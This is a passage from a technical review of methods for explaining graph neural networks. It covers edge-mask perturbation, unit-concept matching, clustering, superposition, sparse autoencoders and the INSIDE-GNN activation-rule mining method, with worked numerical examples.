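If the degrees are recomputed after the bond is deleted, the score rises by 0.184, so the bond seems to count against the class. If the original degrees are kept, the score falls by 0.029 and the bond seems to support the class. The sign of the bond's importance therefore depends on whether the implementation recomputes degrees. A layer with plain sums has no degrees to recompute, and its score is 1 both before and after the deletion, so the bond seems irrelevant.

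In all three cases, the unit stays on at the left carbon, turns off at the right carbon and turns on at the nitrogen. The total does not show this exchange, and no one would arrive at the description "carbon next to nitrogen" from any entry in the table. We also could not tell from the activations alone whether the score had gone up or down.

With a soft mask, the result here also depends on where the search starts. Suppose both bonds have the same weight and the degrees stay fixed. The score is lowest when that weight is about 0.61, so a search that starts at 0.5 moves towards 0 and marks neither bond, while one that starts at 0.9 moves towards 1 and marks both, as long as the size penalty is weak.

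Published software differs on the same detail. *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026) reports that the GNNExplainer in PyTorch Geometric, a widely used library, applies the mask after the division by degree. *Amortised Post-Hoc Explanation with Exact Preservation for Dynamic Graph Anomaly Detectors* (2026) likewise takes the degrees from the unmasked graph. For networks that use edge weights as a filter, however, *Explain Graph Neural Networks to Understand Weighted Graph Features in Node Classification* (2020) argues that the mask should affect the normalisation too.

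Di Mauro and colleagues measured how much the kind of removal matters in trained networks. They ranked the edges of each graph twice, once with each kind of removal, and scored both rankings with both kinds. In 10 of 11 combinations of a dataset with a GCN or an attention-based network, how the two rankings compared depended on the kind of removal used for scoring. In nine of those, each ranking changed the output more under the kind of removal that had produced it. In GIN, which uses plain sums, the two kinds of removal gave the same result, as expected from the theory. They do not call either kind correct, but recommend that researchers report which one they used.

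### Graphs the network has never seen

Another problem is that the last row of the chain's table describes three atoms with no bonds between them, whereas the molecules in the training data are mostly connected. Training shapes a network's output only on graphs like the ones it was trained on. If the prediction changes on a heavily masked graph, the missing part may have mattered, or the prediction may have changed only because the network was never trained on similar graphs. Researchers call this the out-of-distribution problem.

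Better masks do not solve it. Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *NICE*, used the known correct explanations of benchmark graphs as masks, and the network's internal vectors still moved clearly away from those of the original graphs. They trace part of the shift to the multiplication itself. A weight below 1 shrinks every message along its edge, and the effect builds up over the layers: a signal that crosses three bonds of weight 0.5 arrives at roughly an eighth of its size. Their alternative mixes each message $\mathbf{m}$ with a random vector $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ of the same length:

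$$\sqrt{\rho}\,\mathbf{m} + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$$

At $\rho = 1$ the message is intact, and at $\rho = 0$ only noise is left, but the expected squared length is the same for every $\rho$. Across eight benchmarks, the resulting method recovered more of the known important edges than the best competitor, by 8.67% on average. But a vector of normal length can still be abnormal in other ways. For example, messages that come straight from a ReLU contain no negative numbers, while about half the entries of a random vector are negative.

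Other repairs change the graph or the network. *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes ProxyExplainer, which builds substitute graphs that resemble the training data, and MixupExplainer, which uses graph augmentation for the same purpose. *RAW-Explainer* (2025) trains a second network on graphs with randomly dropped edges and uses it to evaluate the masked graphs. The second network handles missing edges better, but the mask then partly reflects that network instead of the one being explained. The 2020 work with the black and blue edges replaces unneeded messages with a learned constant vector, because a network trained on well-connected nodes can become unstable when their degrees drop.

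The activation matrix avoids the problem because it records the units' activations on real, unaltered graphs. Methods that generate a new graph to illustrate a unit also have this problem.

### Objections to masks, and a reply

Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues object that perturbation methods leave the hidden layers unexamined. *What Does My GNN Really Capture?*, by Veyrin-Forrer, Kamal and colleagues, is meant for a scientist whose network predicts accurately and who wants to learn from it. A mask for one molecule gives that scientist little to apply to the next. PGExplainer helps by explaining all graphs in the same way, and Ying and colleagues' method can align the masks of one class and merge them into a typical subgraph, but both methods still summarise what the output depends on.

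Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues also object that people tend to take everything inside a mask as a cause of the prediction, even when the same kind of node is just as common outside it. From GNNExplainer's Mutagenicity example, a reader could wrongly conclude that carbon rings make molecules mutagenic, although both classes contain them. Fixing the mask's size makes this problem worse. If the network needed only an NO₂ group, a mask with a required size of 10 would have to include other parts of the molecule, and nothing in the mask would distinguish them from the group. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues note that choosing this size is not trivial.

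These objections are fair, but they mostly limit what we can conclude from a mask, and they do not show that looking at activations is a substitute. A perturbation method changes the input and measures the effect on the output, so it tests dependence, subject to the problems of deletion and unusual graphs, whereas a list of active units does not. A last-layer unit whose class weights are zero can be highly active without affecting the score, so a high value does not establish that a component plays a role in the decision, contrary to what Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues write.

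Activation-pattern methods also use perturbation to check that their groups of units matter. They turn each group into a mask, remove the nodes it marks and measure the change in the prediction. Their reported deletion fidelity on this test is better than that of GNNExplainer and PGExplainer. The table compares the two families.

| | Input perturbation | Activation patterns |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers query | The network's output on altered copies of a graph | The hidden units' values on many unaltered graphs |
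| What comes out | A mask over the edges, and sometimes the features, of one graph | A property that matches a unit, or a group of units that are active together |
| What it can show | That a prediction changes when part of the graph is missing | Where a unit or group is active, in any layer and across a dataset |
| What it cannot show alone | Which property of the marked part the network computed | Whether the prediction depends on those units |
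| Main risk | The result may reflect the kind of removal or an unusual graph | The units may accompany a class without affecting its score |

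## Matching single hidden units to concepts

Researchers can examine the units of a layer one at a time, instead of adding them all up as a class activation map does. They list concepts, properties that are true or false of each node, and for each unit look for the concept that is true at the nodes where the unit is active. The method began with image networks, where a concept is true or false of each pixel.

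### Network dissection

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) collected images in which people had labelled scenes, objects, parts, materials and textures, mostly pixel by pixel. Automatically added colour labels brought the total to 1,197 concepts. For each unit, they found the threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions. They enlarged the unit's grid of activations to the size of the image, marked the region above the threshold and compared it with the labelled region of every concept. They scored the overlap by intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels in both regions divided by the number in at least one. If a unit's best concept scored above 0.04, they called the unit a detector for that concept.

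A cut-off of 0.04 is stricter than it sounds, because a unit that is active at 0.5% of positions can score at most 0.05 against a concept that covers 10% of them, even if it is active only within that concept. Bau and colleagues also asked people whether the labels fitted the image regions where each unit was most active. For the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer the figures were 37% and 82%, because the list had few concepts for the simple patterns found there.

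They then tested whether it makes sense to describe single units at all. The units of a layer are the axes of a space, and those axes can be rotated so that each new unit is a mixture of all the old ones. If the next layer reverses the rotation, the network's output stays the same. After a random rotation of a layer of 256 units, the number of different concepts that had a detector fell by 80%. So in this network the concepts lined up with individual units far more than with arbitrary directions. A follow-up, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), reached the same conclusion.

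### Combining concepts into formulas

A single word often describes a unit too crudely, so Mu and Andreas (2020) joined concepts with AND, OR and NOT in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*. Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023) give the example "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*. According to *CoSy* (2024), the researcher sets the length of the formula in advance, and a program builds it one concept at a time, keeping the candidates with the highest IoU.

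Allowing longer formulas can't worsen the best match for a unit, because the program has more formulas to choose from. A higher score is therefore weak evidence of a better understanding of the unit. A good match also doesn't show that the network reasons well. Mu and Andreas found that units with clear formulas were associated with accurate predictions in image classification, but when the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, the units that matched shallow cues were associated with wrong answers.

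### Scoring a unit on graphs

Xuanyuan and colleagues brought this method to graph networks. For MUTAG, they wrote about 30 base concepts. Some give an atom's element, some give its number of neighbours, and the rest describe those neighbours, as in "is next to a nitrogen", "is next to two oxygens" or "has a neighbour with exactly two neighbours". A program can compute all of these from the graph, so nobody has to label anything by hand. Each concept turns a graph into a list of 0s and 1s, one per node, in the same format as one unit's column in the activation matrix.

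For one graph, let $C$ be the set of nodes where the concept is true, $A_\tau$ the set where the unit's activation is above a threshold $\tau$, and $h_v$ the activation at node $v$. The score is

$$s = \frac{|C \cap A_\tau|}{|C \cup A_\tau|} \cdot \frac{\sum_{v \in C \cap A_\tau} h_v}{\sum_{v} h_v}$$

The first factor is the IoU, and the second is the share of the unit's total activation that falls on nodes in both sets. The signs in the published equations are inconsistent. In the form used here, a score of 1 means a perfect match.

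Suppose a graph has four nodes with activations 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1, the threshold is 0.5, and the concept is true of nodes 1, 2 and 4. The unit is active at nodes 1, 2 and 3. Two nodes are in both sets and four are in at least one, so the IoU is 0.5. The two shared nodes account for 1.7 of the total activation of 2.5, or 0.68. The score is 0.5 × 0.68 = 0.34. If the activations were 0.9, 0.8, 0.51 and 0, the IoU would be the same but the score would rise to 0.38, because less of the activation would lie outside the concept.

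The program averages this score over all the training graphs for each of several thresholds and keeps the best result. Choosing the threshold that gives the best match somewhat inflates the scores. Bau and colleagues instead fixed each unit's threshold before they looked at any concept.

The second factor partly addresses a weakness of the image method. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, object that a formula fitted only to the highest activations leaves the rest of the unit's range unexplained, and fit separate formulas to several ranges. The graph score at least counts activation below the threshold against the match, although the formula still does not describe that activation.

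### Searching for the best formula

Unit A, which has weights of −0.5 for carbon and 1 for nitrogen, shows how the search can go wrong. The table lists the scores of three descriptions at a threshold of 0 on four small molecules, drawn without hydrogens.

| Description | C–N–C | C–N | Aniline | C–C–N | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next to a nitrogen | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| Has exactly one neighbour | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.82 |
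| Next to a nitrogen, or a nitrogen with one neighbour | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.88 |

The formula "has exactly one neighbour" matches unit A perfectly on the first three molecules. It cannot be right in general, because unit A is off at both ends of a chain of carbons, but only the fourth molecule shows this. Even with that molecule included, raising the threshold to 0.1 would lift the formula's average score from 0.82 to 0.86. A search on real data uses many more molecules, which rules out most accidental matches like this one, but it also has far more formulas to try. Xuanyuan and colleagues calculate the scores on the same training graphs they use to choose the formula, so the selection itself may account for some of the match.

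Trying every formula would take too long. About 30 base concepts and their negations give 60 terms, and joining three of them with AND or OR gives 864,000 formulas, many of them equivalent. Xuanyuan and colleagues instead use a beam search of width 10. It keeps the ten best-scoring single terms, then joins each of these to every term with AND and with OR. It keeps the best ten of the resulting 1,200 candidates and repeats the process until the formulas reach the chosen length.

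A beam search can miss the best formula. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) points this out and proposes an exact search for image networks. In the third description above, the part "a nitrogen with one neighbour" averages only 0.42 by itself, so a search that kept a single candidate at each step would drop it and could not build the full formula from it. A beam width of 10 makes this less likely.

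### Adding a picture

Each formula comes with a drawing, which Xuanyuan and colleagues call a graph concept activation map. They pick the training graph in which the unit's activation is highest and colour each node by the unit's activation at that node multiplied by the unit's class weight, as in a class activation map for a single unit. Each edge gets the sum of the values at its two ends. If unit A had a weight of 2 for "mutagenic", each carbon in the chain C–N–C would get 0.316, the nitrogen 0, and each bond 0.316.

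The colours leave out the nitrogen because its value is 0, but the formula can still include it through the phrase "next to a nitrogen". The graph is an example from the dataset and has the same limits as any single top example.

To explain a whole class, Xuanyuan and colleagues show the formulas and maps of the units with positive weights for that class. To explain a single prediction, they rank the units by either their weights or a number between 0 and 1 learned for each unit. They learn these numbers the way GNNExplainer learns a weight for each edge.

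### What the units matched

In the MUTAG network, unit 50 matched the nitro group, NO₂, and unit 0 matched carbon rings. Xuanyuan and colleagues note that nitro groups and aromatic rings are known signs of mutagenicity. Unit 22 was active on atoms in neither structure and counted towards a prediction of "not mutagenic". Unit 28 matched atoms other than fluorine and chlorine that had exactly one carbon neighbour.

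The base concepts do not include belonging to a ring, so no formula can express it. The researchers inferred the label "carbon ring" from a formula about neighbours and a picture. The nitro label has firmer support, because a formula can express a nitrogen next to two oxygens. But MUTAG comes from a study of aromatic and heteroaromatic nitro compounds, so nearly every molecule in it should contain both a ring and a nitro group, and their presence alone can hardly separate the classes. The network uses sum pooling and could be relying on the number of rings and nitro groups, which the formulas do not capture.

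In Reddit-Binary, unit 51 was active where a few users reply to many others, a sign of a question-and-answer thread. Unit 46 was active for users more than one step away from any well-connected user, such as those at the end of a long chain of comments.

In IMDB-Binary, almost all active units depended on a node's degree, and many had a perfect score of 1. If every node starts with the same value, a first-layer unit can respond only to degree, so good matches with a list full of degree thresholds are less surprising than they look. Unit 21 was active at nodes with a degree of at most 7 and counted strongly towards "action". Unit 12 was active at nodes with a degree of at most 5 and counted strongly towards "romance". An actor with three collaborators activates both units, while one with six activates only unit 21. Both descriptions are accurate, but the network may be using the difference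 between the two units, which neither description captures.

Some units also duplicated each other. In the MUTAG network, at least three units matched the nitro group with slightly different formulas, though the sizes of their activations could differ greatly. Training does not force units to differ, and removing one of several duplicates may change the prediction very little. Other units matched a concept well but hardly affected the output. In IMDB-Binary, some detectors of well-connected nodes had positive weights for both genres, so they did little to distinguish them.

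### Scores, importance and training

To test whether the well-matched units are also the important ones, Xuanyuan and colleagues trained ten networks per dataset on different splits of the data. They measured a unit's importance by how much its contribution to the score varies between classes, averaged over all graphs. A unit that adds the same amount to both classes' scores therefore has an importance of zero.

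For MUTAG and Reddit-Binary, most units, including the most important ones, scored near 0.5. The researchers left out IMDB-Binary because almost all its units scored highly. They consider 0.5 good enough for an explanation, but report no test in which people used the formulas to predict activations. A unit can average 0.5 because both factors are about 0.71 in every graph, or because the formula is perfect in half the graphs and useless in the rest.

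The matches generally got worse with more training. Xuanyuan and colleagues trained networks on both datasets for between 1 and 400 epochs (passes through the training data), and the last layer's average score tended to fall as the number of epochs rose. On MUTAG, the networks trained for 100 and 400 epochs had the same test accuracy, but the formulas fitted one of them much better. In Bau and colleagues' image network, by contrast, detectors for objects and parts began to appear only after about 10,000 training steps.

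The list of concepts may explain the difference. One epoch on MUTAG is at most six updates (188 molecules in batches of 32), so the network's weights are still close to their random starting values. Even with random weights, a unit responds to some simple mixture of nearby elements and numbers of neighbours, which is what the base concepts describe. If so, a high score does not show that the network has learned the concept, and a falling score may mean that training moves the units towards properties missing from the list.

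Xuanyuan and colleagues also trained networks with ten layers, in which the average score declined from layer to layer. They suspect this is linked to oversmoothing, the tendency of node vectors to become alike in deep graph networks. A simpler explanation is again the list of concepts, which only describe a node and its surroundings up to two edges away, while a unit in the tenth layer can depend on everything within ten edges.

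### Choosing the concepts

Bau and colleagues acknowledged that a unit gets a low score if its concept is missing from the list. Lee and colleagues consider it difficult to obtain a comprehensive list of labelled concepts for images. Such a list is easier to build for graphs, since any property that a program can compute can serve as a concept. *What Does a Chemical Language Model Know About Molecules?* (2026) writes its concepts in SMARTS, a notation for chemical patterns, and matches them to the internal features of a model that reads molecules as text. The same patterns would add rings and functional groups to the list for a graph network.

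A longer list of concepts also raises the chance of an accidental match, such as the one between unit A and "has exactly one neighbour". If two concepts are true of the same atoms throughout a dataset, no score computed on that dataset can show which one the unit follows. That would require molecules with atoms for which only one of the concepts is true.

### Clusters instead of units

Describing units one by one assumes that the network keeps its concepts in separate units. *GCExplainer* (Magister, Kazhdan and colleagues, 2021) avoids this assumption by clustering every node's full vector after the last message-passing layer. It uses k-means, which starts from $k$ centres, assigns each vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats these last two steps. *GCExplainer* treats each cluster as a concept and illustrates it with the ego-graphs of the five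 nodes nearest the cluster's centre. A person chooses $k$ and the radius of the ego-graphs.

K-means uses only distances between vectors, which a rotation leaves unchanged, so the clusters would stay the same under the rotation that eliminated most of Bau and colleagues' detectors. The method also needs no list of concepts, but someone has to work out what the drawings have in common. Each node belongs to exactly one cluster, even though an atom can be both in a ring and next to a nitrogen.

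Magister and colleagues used two measures. Completeness is the accuracy of a simple classifier given only the cluster assignments. Purity is the number of edits needed to turn one of a cluster's drawn subgraphs into another, so 0 is best.

| Dataset | Completeness | Network accuracy | Average purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Grid | 1.000 | 0.952 | 0.000 |
| BA-Shapes | 0.964 | 0.956 | 3.375 |
| Reddit-Binary | 0.967 | 0.899 | 5.400 |
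| Mutagenicity | 0.713 | 0.869 | 6.968 |

The clusters work well on BA-Grid and BA-Shapes, artificial graphs in which the network classifies nodes and the grids or houses that matter are known. On Mutagenicity, they lose much of the information the network uses, and subgraphs in the same cluster differ by about seven edits on average. Magister and colleagues did not know the right settings for real data, so they suggest that more clusters might help. High completeness shows that the clusters contain enough information to predict the class, but the network may use other information.

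### Features that share units

Superposition is a more basic problem for describing single units. It is usually defined as a network representing more features than it has units, so that features share units. One unit may then be active for both nitro groups and rings, so no single concept will match it well.

Pertl, Xuanyuan and Liò (2025), in *Superposition in Graph Neural Networks*, studied this in small networks trained on artificial graphs. They treat a feature as a direction in the space of a layer's units. To find it, they train a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict a concept from the vectors, and take the direction of the probe's weights. They then count how many separate directions the features effectively occupy. If $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the matrix that has one feature direction per row, and $p_i$ is each value's share of their sum, the count is

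$$\text{EffRank} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\right)$$

The superposition index is the number of features divided by their effective rank. Four features at right angles to each other have an index of 1. If they coincide in two pairs, the effective rank is 2, so the index is 2.

In one experiment, the graphs contained rings of three to six nodes, and each node's only input was its degree. One label was true if a graph had both a triangle and a ring of six, and the other if it had both a square and a ring of five. Each layer had 16 units for only four ring concepts, so the concepts did not have to share units. Pertl and colleagues trained 250 networks of each type and counted how often two concepts had nearly the same direction (an absolute cosine above 0.9, which means an angle of less than about 26 degrees between their lines). The third type, GAT, learns how much weight to give each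 neighbour.

| Network | Pooling | One or more pairs, before pooling | All pairs, before pooling | One or more pairs, after pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | Average | 87.8% | 15.1% | 44.9% |
| GCN | Maximum | 78.8% | 6.7% | 20.2% |
| GIN | Average | 44.4% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| GIN | Maximum | 41.2% | 0.4% | 9.2% |
| GAT | Average | 64.1% | 2.4% | 10.0% |
| GAT | Maximum | 63.0% | 0.7% | 12.2% |

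Directions often overlapped even when the networks had spare units, mostly those for rings of similar size, such as triangles and squares. Many of these networks were still highly accurate. Maximum pooling reduced the overlap at the nodes, though for GIN and GAT it slightly increased the overlap after pooling.

Lack of space cannot explain this overlap. Pertl and colleagues point out that message passing detects rings of different sizes through many of the same short walks, so the detectors for these rings have much in common. The probes may add to the overlap, because a probe counted as successful with an AUC of 0.60, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If a network barely distinguishes triangles from squares, both probes may pick up the same rough signal that a node is in some small ring, which could account for some of the overlap.

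The choice of pooling also affects whether features line up with single units. Pertl and colleagues measured this by dividing the largest component of each feature direction by the direction's length, which gives 1 if the feature lies on one unit and 0.25 if it spreads evenly over 16. This value generally rose as they moved the pooling from an average towards a maximum. An average passes the same training signal to every node, whereas pooling closer to a maximum favours the largest values and therefore features concentrated in one unit. Xuanyuan and colleagues' networks used sums, which also pass the same signal to every node, so their pooling did not encourage one concept per unit in this way.

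### Sparse autoencoders

If features are spread over several units, one can try to separate them before describing them. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that learns to rebuild each node's vector from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions:

$$\mathbf{v}_i \approx W\boldsymbol{\alpha}_i + \mathbf{b}$$

The columns of $W$ are the directions, $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant, and $\boldsymbol{\alpha}_i$ measures how strongly each direction is present at node $i$. All but the $k$ largest entries of $\boldsymbol{\alpha}_i$ are zero. Each direction is meant to represent one concept, even where each unit mixes several.

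MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, looked for single units that match concepts in GraphCast, DeepMind's weather model. GraphCast is a graph network with 40,962 nodes spread over the globe, 16 message-passing layers and 512 units per node. They trained autoencoders on its eighth layer, including one with 4,096 directions, of which 32 could be active at a node. They checked which single direction and which single unit best predicted where people had marked tropical cyclones on weather maps.

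The best direction reached an F1 score of 0.48, compared with 0.01 for the best unit. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of cyclones found, and 1 is perfect. The gap probably understates how much information the unit carries about cyclones. Nodes without a cyclone outnumber those with one by about 10,000 to 1, so a detector that found 90% of cyclone nodes and raised false alarms at only 1% of the others would still score about 0.02 over all nodes. For atmospheric rivers, which are long bands of moist air, the best single unit reached 0.30 and came close to the autoencoders. For blocking, in which a weather pattern stalls, no direction scored above 0.1. Whether a single unit is enough therefore depends on the concept, even within one network.

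MacMillan and Ouellette also ran two checks that would be useful for molecules. First, they trained an autoencoder on a copy of GraphCast with random weights. Its directions also followed daily and seasonal cycles, so these cycles alone are not evidence of learning, although the trained network's directions appeared more closely tied to weather. Second, they changed the strength of the cyclone direction while the model was forecasting Hurricane Ida. The predicted storm grew stronger or weaker along with the direction, which shows that the forecast depends on it. Increasing the direction by 50% produced an unphysical runaway storm.

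Some directions followed the layout of GraphCast's grid instead of the weather, so separating features does not guarantee that each one is meaningful. The method also needs a great deal of data. The autoencoders learned from 2.39 billion node vectors, about 18,000 times the number of atoms in the Mutagenicity dataset (131,488).

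## Finding groups of hidden units that are active together

A property spread over several units may not match any one of them well, but it can still appear in the activation matrix as a group of units active at the same nodes. INSIDE-GNN, the method of Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues, searches for such groups and links each to one of the two classes that the network predicts. It requires no list of concepts and no additional network.

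### Activation rules

An activation rule $S \to c$ consists of a set $S$ of units from one layer and a class $c$. A node activates the rule if every unit in $S$ is active at that node. A graph activates the rule if at least one of its nodes does. The rule's support is the set of graphs that activate it and that the network assigns to class $c$. Because $c$ is the predicted class, not the true label, the support can include misclassified graphs.

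Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues give a toy example with four graphs, 21 nodes and a layer of six units. The table lists the active units at each node, in order.

| Graph | Predicted class | Active units at each node |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | {1,2,6}, {3,4,5}, {1,2,6}, {2,6}, {3,5} |
| 2 | 1 | {1,3,4,5}, {1,3,5,6}, {1,3,4,5}, {3,5}, {3,5,6} |
| 3 | 0 | none, {2,3,5,6}, {4,5}, {5}, {2,5,6} |
| 4 | 0 | {2,6}, {3,4,5}, {2,6}, {2,6}, {3,5}, {2} |

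Units 1 and 6 are both active at the first and third nodes of graph 1 and at the second node of graph 2. They are never active together in graphs 3 and 4. The support of the rule {1,6} → 1 is therefore graphs 1 and 2.

A layer of 20 units has over a million possible sets of units, many of them nearly identical. Listing the frequent ones would produce far too many, as happened with an earlier method that mined rules from a different kind of network. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues want a short list in which every rule adds information, so they score a rule by how much it would surprise someone who already knows some basic statistics and the rules already on the list. The idea comes from FORSIED, a general framework for finding patterns in data.

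### The background model

At the start, this imagined person knows at how many nodes each unit is active and how many units are active at each node. The background model turns this knowledge into a probability $P_{vk}$ that unit $k$ is active at node $v$. The probabilities in each row and each column must add up to the real totals. Many tables of probabilities meet this condition, and Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, because any other would assume something the person does not know. For a table of 0s and 1s, this gives

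$$P_{vk} = \frac{e^{\lambda_v + \mu_k}}{1 + e^{\lambda_v + \mu_k}}$$

The number $\lambda_v$ is high for nodes with many active units, and $\mu_k$ is high for units that are active at many nodes. A program adjusts these numbers until the totals match.

At an atom where 18 of 20 units are active, almost any set of units is active together, so the atom provides little information about any particular set. Because the model uses the row totals, it assigns most units a high probability of being active there, and the atom contributes little to the score.

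### Scoring a rule

If the model gave an active unit a probability of $P$, seeing that it is active provides $-\log_2 P$ bits of information. This is 1 bit for a probability of 0.5 and almost nothing for 0.99. The information content of a rule in a collection of graphs $\mathcal{G}$ is

$$\mathrm{IC}(S, \mathcal{G}) = \sum_{G \in \mathcal{G}} \max_{v} \sum_{k \in S} -\log_2 P_{vk}$$

The outer sum includes only graphs that activate the rule. If several nodes of a graph activate it, only the most informative one counts. The published definition takes the maximum over all nodes of the graph, but the worked example uses only those that activate the rule. A follow-up from the same group, *Improving the quality of rule-based GNN explanations* (Kamal, Vincent and colleagues), adds this restriction to the formula.

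Larger sets provide more information but are harder to take in, so the score divides the information content by a description length of 0.6 per unit plus 1:

$$\mathrm{SI}(S, \mathcal{G}) = \frac{\mathrm{IC}(S, \mathcal{G})}{0.6\,|S| + 1}$$

Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues rightly call this a slight preference for shorter rules. Adding a unit without losing any supporting graphs raises the ratio whenever the unit's information exceeds 0.6 times the current ratio. If all units were equally informative, a larger set supported by the same graphs would always score higher, so only the loss of supporting graphs would keep rules short.

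The final score compares the two classes:

$$\omega_c\,\mathrm{SI}(S, \mathcal{G}^c) - \omega_{\bar{c}}\,\mathrm{SI}(S, \mathcal{G}^{\bar{c}})$$

Here $\mathcal{G}^c$ contains the graphs that the network assigns to class $c$, and $\mathcal{G}^{\bar{c}}$ contains the rest. The weights compensate for classes of unequal size. If the network divides the AIDS dataset into 400 and 1,600 molecules, as the labels do, the weight is 4 for the smaller class and 1 for the larger. A rule then scores zero if it holds in half of each class and carries the same information per molecule in both.

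For the toy rule, the published background model gives units 1 and 6 probabilities of 0.729 and 0.346 at the activating nodes of graph 1, which contributes 1.99 bits. At the activating node of graph 2, the probabilities are 0.999 and 0.474, which adds 1.08 bits. The total is 3.07 bits, or 3.13 if the probabilities are truncated to two decimals, as Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues do. Dividing by the description length of 2.2 gives about 1.4. This is also the final score, because the other class contributes nothing and both weights are 1.

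These probabilities do not fit the toy data well. Unit 1 is active at 5 of the 21 nodes, but its column in the published model adds up to 13.6. The columns seem to be sorted by frequency instead of unit number. Matching them to the units by frequency raises the information content to 3.85 bits and the score to 1.75. The mismatch does not affect the method, but it matters to anyone checking an implementation against the example.

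### Chance and duplicates

A group of units can score highly even if they are active together no more often than expected by chance. Suppose two unrelated units are each active at half of all atoms. They are then both active at about a quarter of atoms, so nearly every 30-atom molecule contains such an atom and adds about 2 bits to the score. In the toy data, units 1 and 6 are both active at 3 nodes, compared with 2.4 expected by chance.

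Subtracting the other class's score removes chance combinations that are equally common in both classes, but not if one class has larger graphs. A combination that occurs by chance at 1% of nodes appears in about 18% of graphs with 20 nodes and 33% of graphs with 40 nodes. INSIDE-GNN could therefore link the combination to the class with larger graphs, even though its units are active together only by chance.

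Duplicate units cause a different problem. If one of the nitro-group units in Xuanyuan and colleagues' MUTAG network is active at an atom, we can expect its duplicates to be active there too. But the background model treats all cells as independent, so it counts the information from each unit in full. A group can therefore consist of units that each compute the same property, rather than units that jointly represent one.

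### Making the next rule add something

After the search finds the best rule, the program sets $P_{vk}$ to 1 for every unit in the rule at every node that activates it. These cells now provide no information, so the same rule would score zero in the next round. All other cells keep their probabilities.

In the toy data, the set {1,2,6} shows how the update for {1,6} affects the score of a similar rule. The set is active only in graph 1, at the two nodes that also activate {1,6}. It scores 1.01 with the published probabilities. After the update, only unit 2 still provides information at those nodes, and the score falls to 0.30.

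The update removes repetition in the matrix, but different rules can still have the same meaning. If a second group of units responds to the same atoms as the first, its cells are still unexplained, so it can score highly. This seems to happen in practice, since several of Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues' rules for Mutagenicity led to the same molecular fragment.

### The search

The program runs separately for each layer and class. It finds the highest-scoring rule, updates the background model and searches again. It stops after ten rules or when the best remaining score is below 10.

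To find the best rule, the program goes through the units one by one, creating one branch that includes the unit and one that leaves it out. At any point it has a set $S$ of chosen units and a set $T$ of units it could still add. In a layer of 20 units, following every branch to the end would mean scoring all 1,048,575 non-empty sets for each new rule.

The program saves time by adding units to $S$ as long as the supporting graphs stay the same. In the toy data, every class-1 graph with a node where unit 1 is active also has a node where units 1 and 6 are both active. The program therefore extends {1} to {1,6} and never scores {1} alone. This shortcut can miss a shorter rule with a higher score, for example when the added unit has a probability close to 1, so that it lengthens the description and adds almost nothing else.

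The same step can be ambiguous, because different nodes can support different extensions. The empty set can be extended to either {1,6} or {3,4,5}, since both occur in the two class-1 graphs, but no node has all five units active. If the program simply added unit 1 and then unit 6, it would never reach {3,4,5}. The actual program presumably handles this case, although Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues do not explain how.

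The program also abandons a branch if even an optimistic estimate for it is below the best score so far. To write this estimate, let $I_v(S)$ be the information from the units of $S$ at node $v$. No rule in the branch can score higher than

$$\omega_c\,\frac{\sum_{G} \max_v I_v(S \cup T)}{0.6\,|S| + 1} \;-\; \omega_{\bar{c}}\,\frac{\sum_{G'} \max_v I_v(S)}{0.6\,|S \cup T| + 1}$$

The graphs $G$ are those in class $c$ that activate $S$, and the graphs $G'$ are those in the other class that activate all of $S \cup T$. The published formula joins $S$ and $T$ with the symbol for "and", but the argument works only with their union.

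Any rule $B$ in the branch contains $S$ and perhaps some units of $T$. In class $c$, adding units to $S$ can only remove supporting graphs, and each remaining graph provides at most the information from all the units in $S \cup T$. The estimate therefore keeps every graph that supports $S$, counts the information from all of $S \cup T$ for each, and divides by the smallest possible description length. For the class that counts against the rule, it includes only graphs that activate all of $S \cup T$, since these are certain to activate $B$. It counts only the information from $S$ for each, which is the least they can provide, and divides by the largest possible description length. The estimate never understates the term for class $c$ or overstates the term for the other class.

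In the toy data, this estimate is 6.0 for all rules that contain unit 1, while the best of them scores 1.4. Early in the search, the estimate is therefore too high to exclude many rules. It gets tighter as the program eliminates more units.

The argument also depends on which nodes the second maximum includes. Suppose $S$ is {1}, $T$ is {2}, and each class has one graph. In the class-$c$ graph, both units are active at a node where each had a probability of 0.5, which provides 2 bits. In the other graph, both are active at a node that an earlier rule has fully explained, which provides 0 bits. The rule {1,2} scores 2/2.2 = 0.91. But the second graph also has a node where only unit 1 is active, with a probability of 1/16, which provides 4 bits. Including this node makes the estimate 2/1.6 − 4/2.2 = −0.57, and the program could discard a branch whose best rule scores 0.91.

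The estimate is safe if its second maximum includes only nodes where all of $S \cup T$ is active. It is also safe if every maximum in the score and the estimate runs over all nodes, as in Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues' printed formulas. Kamal and colleagues' version takes the maximum over nodes that activate the current rule, which allows the error in the example.

### Yield and cost

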